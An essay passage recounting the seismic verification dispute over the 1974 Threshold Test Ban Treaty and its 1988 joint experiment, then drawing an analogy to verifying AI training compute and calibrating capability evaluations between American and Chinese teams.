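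In 1974 the two countries signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists estimated the size of Soviet explosions from distant earthquake readings. Magnitude rises with the logarithm of the yield, but the relationship depends on the rock. Commonly used approximations for the main American and Soviet test sites, with the yield Y in kilotons, are:

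Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(Y)

Semipalatinsk: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(Y)

An explosion at the 150-kiloton limit at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, has a seismic magnitude of about 6.08. Anyone who used the Nevada formula would estimate it at about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the seismic wave, so the same explosion has a lower magnitude there.

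American officials knew about this difference and applied a correction, but specialists disagreed about how large it should be. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations. The Soviet government denied them, and many American seismologists thought the readings were consistent with compliance. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reached a similar conclusion in 1988. The treaty called for the two countries to exchange data that would have helped, but only after ratification. The United States hadn't ratified it, partly because of doubts about verification.

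The two governments broke the deadlock with a joint experiment. Soviet scientists went to Nevada to measure an American explosion in August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. The Americans used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and from the speed of the crushing they could calculate the yield without relying on distant seismographs. The two governments also exchanged data on five earlier explosions at each site. The results supported the larger correction, and a new protocol in 1990 allowed on-site measurements of the biggest tests. The treaty took effect that December, after the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test.

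Both governments wanted better relations by 1988, which helped. But the dispute could also be solved because an explosion's yield is the same whoever measures it, and the scientists had a second way to measure it without seeing the bomb's design. They had disagreed because of the rock, which stays the same, so they could use a few well-measured explosions to correct the readings of many others.

Training compute is the closest thing AI has to the yield of a nuclear explosion. The number of operations used in training doesn't depend on whether the parties agree on it, and inspectors can check it against chip records and electricity use. But yield is directly related to destructive power, while the relationship between compute and capability changes so fast that a calibration could be badly out of date within a year.

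A better test may reveal more of a model's ability, but no independent instrument can measure how much remains hidden. American and Chinese teams could still calibrate their methods by testing the same open-weight model, watching each other work, and finding out which differences in their scores came from prompts, tools or token budgets. This would settle some arguments about method, and it would reveal some of each side's elicitation techniques but no secret weights. They would need to repeat the exercise for new models, because the same change in harness can help one model much more than another.
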